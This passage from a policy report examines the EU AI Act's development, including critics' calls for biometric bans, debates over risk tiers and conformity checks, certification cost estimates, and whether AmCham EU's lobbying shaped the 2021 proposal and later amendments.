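The critics wanted some uses of AI banned rather than better checked. According to Stolton, Access Now called for bans on indiscriminate biometric surveillance, on software that reads emotions from faces and on AI systems at borders. It also wanted public registers of the AI and automated decision systems used by public bodies and, in certain cases, by private companies. A register would address part of the problem in the hiring example, where a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked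 her.

Kak and colleagues at AI Now wanted to ban emotion recognition from all important decisions about people's lives, because the science behind it is contested and there is evidence that it amplifies racial and gender bias. For facial recognition, they proposed a moratorium in sensitive areas such as policing, schools and employment. During the moratorium, researchers and affected communities would get enough information to judge the technology, and the communities would have the power to reject it. Belfield and colleagues also wanted a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public places until the EU had specific rules, and noted that scientists had used moratoria before, for example in genetic engineering.

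Businesses replied that the law already protected people. DIGITALEUROPE thought existing legislation provided many safeguards for transparency, accountability and fairness, and that developers could improve matters by telling customers more about what their systems can and can't do. This is a fair answer to people who fear being misidentified, but not to those who object to a camera network because it identifies everybody correctly. DIGITALEUROPE seems to have recognised the difference, since it also encouraged a broad democratic debate on government use of the technology in public spaces.

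Renda and colleagues found that 93 of the position papers they examined mentioned remote biometric identification. At least 19 called for a ban in public spaces, seven for a moratorium and 19 for tight regulation with safeguards. Nearly half of those who wanted a ban were campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations. One of the 34 business papers on the subject supported a ban.

### What falls below the line

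Kak and colleagues thought a single threshold for new obligations was too rigid. They cited a New York City task force on automated decisions, which suggested that spreadsheets might be exempted because they are ordinary. Yet officials have used spreadsheets to automate decisions that harmed people. A prediction that looks trivial can also do damage later if someone uses it to decide who qualifies for a benefit.

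AI Now's best example is an algorithm that matches medical graduates with hospital training posts, where it causes little concern. When New York used it to assign pupils to schools, critics said it made segregation worse. The example supports a point that AI Now and AmCham EU both made, that risk depends on the use. AmCham EU wanted to spare harmless uses from regulation, while AI Now wanted to regulate harmful ones in any sector. AI Now would have covered every system that affects people's opportunities, resources, liberties, legal rights or safety.

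Others preferred more levels of risk. At least six position papers recommended the five-level scale proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body. That scale would fully or partially ban the most dangerous systems and apply progressively lighter rules at the lower levels. Belfield and colleagues accepted a single threshold as a starting point but suggested moving to several tiers. They also wanted the number of people affected to be taken into account. A system that recommends posts on a social network may do little harm with a few thousand users but a great deal with tens of millions, even if the risk to each user is the same.

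More tiers could also have suited business, because moderately risky products would have escaped the heaviest duties. But they would have created more boundaries to argue over, and 74 papers already objected to the single one proposed. Businesses mainly answered that systems below the high-risk line were already regulated. Bitkom saw no major gaps in EU law, and DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in the rules on safety and liability.

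Kak and colleagues had already answered this argument as it applied to data protection law. They argued that the law protects individuals and their personal data, whereas an AI system can disadvantage a whole neighbourhood using patterns that identify nobody. Their example of collective harm was SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. A court in The Hague had stopped SyRI in February 2020 under existing human rights law, which gives some support to Bitkom's position, but the government had been using the system for years by then.

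## What the 2021 proposal adopted, and whether AmCham EU influenced it

The European Commission published the AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021, ten months after AmCham EU's first submission. The proposal was a single law for all sectors. It banned a few practices, set requirements for high-risk AI and added no requirements for most other systems, apart from duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes. The Commission staff's *Impact Assessment* (2021) explains these choices.

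| Subject | AmCham EU's request in 2020 | AI Act proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Existing law first, new law in some sectors if necessary | One law for all sectors, using existing procedures for regulated products | Mostly refused |
| Risk test | Specific use, weighed against benefits | List of specific uses, chosen by potential harm | Partly met |
| Prior assessment | Self-assessment, then market surveillance | Internal checks for most listed uses, outside checks for many regulated products and some biometric systems | Largely met |
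| Training data | Reasonable efforts, with tests of outputs instead of data rules | Binding quality requirements for data | Refused |
| Biometric identification | Guidance, later perhaps targeted legislation | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions; other remote identification high-risk | Mostly refused |
| Labelling | Open to a label in June, doubtful in September | No label, voluntary codes of conduct | September position met |
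| Liability | No joint liability | Left to separate legislation | Postponed |

The proposal's risk test was closer to AmCham EU's position than the White Paper's had been. The Commission dropped the sector filter because it could cover harmless software, such as a court's document management system, and miss dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. It named specific uses instead, including recruitment and credit scoring. Its ten criteria for choosing them included how many people a system could harm, whether they could opt out and whether the harm was reversible. None concerned a system's benefits, which AmCham EU had wanted regulators to weigh.

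The proposal required training data sets to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". Few large data sets could meet that standard if regulators took it literally, so AmCham EU's September warning about unattainable objectives was reasonable. The proposal left out the White Paper's idea of re-training systems in the EU.

The ban on live biometric identification had exceptions for finding missing children and other specific victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects of serious crimes. Separate rules on liability were to follow, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021). AmCham EU did not get what it wanted on liability either, because the Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and keeps joint liability.

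### Why the Commission chose one law

The Commission compared five options: a voluntary label, separate sector acts (Option 2), one law for high-risk AI (Option 3), the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI (Option 3+), and one law for all AI (Option 4). AmCham EU's written answers were closest to Option 2, under which the EU would amend existing laws case by case and pass new ones where none existed.

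The European Commission listed 19 product laws that Option 2 might require it to revise, including those on lifts, toys and aviation. Each could define AI differently. A company that sold speech software to hospitals and recruiters might have to follow two definitions and prepare two sets of documents for two authorities. The Commission also expected the revisions to take a long time and new rules to come only after a problem had caused public concern. In the meantime, member states might pass their own laws and divide the single market.

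Uses that threaten fundamental rights were even harder to fit into sector law. The law on lifts can cover AI in a lift, but no equivalent EU law covered recruitment software. The Commission did not want to put AI rules into the GDPR, which applies to personal data whatever technology processes it. Recruitment software would therefore have needed its own act, as would many other uses of AI.

The Commission acknowledged that Option 2's rules, each written for one use of AI, would probably limit the risks of that use better than a general law could. It also expected overall costs to be low, though it could not quantify them. But it rejected the option mainly because people would have no new protection from AI uses not covered by a sector act.

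The Commission's comparison was somewhat unfair to Option 2, because it defined the option as having no common approach and no forum for cooperation between authorities, then counted the resulting inconsistency against it. Lawmakers could have written sector acts with a shared definition of AI and a joint board of regulators. AmCham EU had asked for coordinated and harmonised enforcement. But a shared definition would not have created the missing law on recruitment, so the Commission's main objection is still valid.

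The single law also gave the Commission a suitable legal basis. The Commission's *European Union Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the single market, and on Article 16, which concerns data protection.

The Commission chose Option 3+. It estimated that Option 4 would have led to compliance costs of up to €3 billion in 2025, mostly for systems where the extra trust had little value. Option 3+ limited the mandatory costs to between €100 million and €500 million, assuming 5% to 15% of AI applications were high-risk.

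Sector-specific law still kept a large role. For medical devices, toys and machinery, the AI requirements would apply directly, but companies would show compliance through the procedures they already used. For cars, aircraft and trains, EU lawmakers would only have to take the requirements into account when they next changed the rules for those products. Authorities that already supervised a product would also supervise the AI in it, much as AmCham EU had asked.

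### Who would check high-risk systems

Under the 2021 proposal, how a developer would prove compliance depended on the system's purpose. For example, if AI in a medical scanner helped to diagnose cancer and the scanner already needed a certificate from a notified body, that body would check the AI requirements at the same time. The Commission did not want to disrupt procedures that manufacturers already knew.

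The developer of a hiring tool would carry out the assessment itself. The developer would have to test the tool, document how it met every requirement, run a quality management system and enter the tool in a public EU database. The same rules would apply to AI that scores loan applicants, marks exams or helps decide who receives benefits.

Remote biometric identification was the exception among these stand-alone systems. The European Commission thought its risks to fundamental rights were high enough to require an outside check by a notified body. A developer could still avoid this check by following harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for meeting the law's requirements. The Commission expected many of these standards to be ready in three to four years, about when the law would start to apply, so the exception might have made little difference in practice.

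The Commission said it relied on internal checks because AI was changing quickly, regulation was at an early stage, and expertise in auditing AI was "just about to be accumulated". But elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that assessment by notified bodies "would be more effective" than internal checks at protecting fundamental rights. Apart from biometric identification, the systems it left to internal checks were mainly those that endangered these rights.

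These positions are compatible if there are too few competent assessors, because a certificate from someone who doesn't understand the system gives false confidence. The proposal also gave the Commission the power to phase in outside assessment by notified bodies for other listed uses, though it set no date for doing so.

AmCham EU got less than it wanted on market surveillance. It had proposed that authorities investigate when someone suspected a problem, but the Commission planned for them to carry out systematic checks on their own initiative. Inspectors could demand documents, data and source code, and order a company to withdraw a system. In the earlier example of a hiring tool that favours men, an authority could compare the results for men and women without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. That would work only if member states paid for enough inspectors. The Commission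 estimated that each state would need between one and 25 full-time staff.

The Commission's proposal also covered systems that keep learning. The developer could describe in advance how the system would change, and the first assessment would cover those changes. Any other substantial change would require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed a similar plan for medical software in 2019.

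### The cost of outside checks

Renda and colleagues estimated that a certificate for one AI system would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average if a notified body examined the system itself. They assumed the system cost €170,000 to develop, so certification would add about 10% to 14% to that cost. In one calculation totalling €19,600, testing accounted for €10,000 and the notified body's review for €6,000. Preparing the technical file accounted for most of the rest.

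The estimates are rough. Experts at a workshop in October 2020 mostly thought the assumed labour cost of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and suggested that testing might cost more because there was no agreed way to test AI. The researchers left out external legal advice and the cost of waiting for a certificate, a delay that was one of the main business complaints.

A notified body could also audit the developer's quality management system and review the documents for each product, instead of testing every system. For a firm of 100 people without a quality management system, the researchers put the initial cost at €193,000 to €330,000, including the first product, and the running cost at €71,400 a year. A company could spread much of this cost over later products, which would help large companies more than a start-up with one product.

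Internal checks would have removed only part of that cost, because the proposal required every provider of high-risk AI to have a quality management system anyway. Of the initial cost, about €65,000 to €98,000 was for outside audits, and the notified body's review of the product documents added €3,000 to €7,500. Most of the rest was for setting up systems and writing documents.

The European Commission used the same estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 for checking a single product, or 2% to 5% of development cost. This excludes the testing and preparation that brought the researchers' estimate to 10% or more, so it understates the full cost of certification.

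The shortage of notified bodies was perhaps a bigger obstacle than money, because higher fees would not have fixed it quickly. Industry experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies for medical devices generally did not offer this kind of examination for software, because of the time, the cost and a lack of expertise.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control panel, was also worried about costs. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains the Board's verdicts on two drafts of the impact assessment. The Board rejected the first draft in December 2020, partly because it was unclear whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. It also found the set of options incomplete. It approved the second draft in March 2021, but asked the Commission to explain where and why the draft's costs differed from those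 in the supporting study.

### Looking for AmCham EU's influence

AmCham EU is more likely to have influenced the choice of internal checks than the limit to high-risk AI, which predates its submission. In February 2020 the Commission seemed to favour outside checks, but by April 2021 it had chosen internal ones for most stand-alone systems. AmCham EU made its submissions between those dates, in June and September 2020, but so did everyone else who asked for internal checks.

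Respondents to the consultation as a whole did not push the Commission towards internal checks. The Commission reported that 28% of respondents supported outside assessment and 21% self-assessment, while 62% favoured a combination of checks before and after launch. Business respondents also liked the combination best, but their second choice was self-assessment rather than outside assessment. This is consistent with influence by business as a group, but it isn't evidence of influence by AmCham EU in particular, whose position on this point was close to Google's.

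The Commission may also have taken self-assessment from EU product law, where it was already a standard procedure for manufacturers, so officials did not need to learn of it from lobbyists. That precedent doesn't fully explain why they chose it for high-risk systems, since product law often requires outside checks for more dangerous products. The shortage of assessors explains that choice fairly well, and the Commission heard about the shortage from its own contractors as well as from AmCham EU.

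Governments were pressing for lighter rules too. In October 2020, 14 member states led by Denmark published a joint paper in which they favoured voluntary measures alongside existing law and said high-risk AI should be the exception. The Commission had reason to listen, because it would need many of those governments' votes in the Council. But it refused the paper's call for a voluntary European label, which the European Parliament and the Council had also called for.

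AmCham EU might also have had some influence on the Commission's decision to reject the label, though this case is less obvious. One of the Commission's reasons was the difficulty of writing standards for a very large number of low-risk systems, which is close to what AmCham EU had argued in September 2020. The Commission also feared high costs for small firms and confusion with the CE mark. However, Renda and colleagues counted at least 21 position papers sceptical of the label, so the Commission could have found these objections in many other papers.

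The adoption of a request that few others made would be better evidence of influence. AmCham EU wanted the companies using high-risk systems to do the self-assessment, but the Commission made providers responsible for it because they control design and development. AmCham EU also wanted a narrow definition of AI, but the Commission started from the broad definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

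The 2021 proposal came closer to AmCham EU's request that whoever retrains a system should take over the legal duties. A customer who substantially modified a high-risk system would become responsible for it as its provider. But EU product law already treated someone who substantially changes a product in a similar way, so this is also weak evidence that AmCham EU influenced the proposal.

No official document examined here credits AmCham EU with a change. The Commission's explanations for choosing a single law and internal checks do not name it, and neither do the two opinions of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Renda and colleagues quote the US Chamber of Commerce by name, but their analysis of the position papers and certification costs does not mention AmCham EU. A quotation would prove only that someone had read the submission, and officials can use an argument without citing its source.

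Meeting records are incomplete because the Commission's rules in 2020 required commissioners, their private offices and directors-general to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but not the more junior officials who do much of the drafting. AmCham EU had good access to the private offices that year, so it could have influenced the proposal. Showing that it did would require evidence such as minutes in which an official accepts its argument, or drafts that changed after a meeting, and neither has turned up.

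### The two disputes after 2021

When the Commission published its proposal, AmCham EU welcomed the risk-based approach, referred readers to its White Paper response and said that its members would study the text. It did not claim to have influenced the proposal. In November 2022, while Parliament and the Council worked on their amendments, AmCham EU was still defending self-assessment. Parliament's lead committees submitted a 665-page report the following May (European Parliament, 2023).

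The Act adopted in 2024 kept the division between outside and internal checks but reversed two of the Commission's 2021 choices. One was the Commission's refusal to let providers decide whether their own systems were high-risk, which it thought would create legal uncertainty. Under the final Act, a provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. A tool that ranks job applicants by profiling them could not be exempted, but a program that finds free slots for interviews probably could, which is consistent with AmCham EU's principle of judging each use.

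The other change favoured the critics. The Commission had rejected a separate assessment of fundamental rights as unnecessary, but the final Act requires one from public bodies and some private users, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers. A supermarket that uses AI for hiring doesn't have to do one. Lawmakers also softened the rule on training data, which now must be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". This is closer to the reasonable efforts that AmCham EU had requested, though many others had objected to the original wording.

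People are still arguing about legal form. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends a "more sectoral approach" to high-risk systems. This approach would apply the AI requirements to more products through sector law, as the Act does for cars and aircraft.

What counts as "high-risk" also remains unsettled. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this by February 2026, but in July the Commission was still consulting on a draft. BSA, a software industry association, responded to the draft in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026).

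In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission wanted to delay both until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. AmCham EU had asked in September 2020 for the law to take account of whether standards and notified bodies were ready. By 2025 the standards were late, which is enough to explain the proposed delay without AmCham EU's submission.

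AmCham EU's digital committee discussed "the Digital Omnibus" with members of the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 24 and 25 November 2026, according to a news item on AmCham EU's web page *Artificial intelligence* (2020). That name covers proposed changes to data and privacy law as well as the amendments to the AI Act, so the meetings are not evidence that the amendments were still being negotiated.
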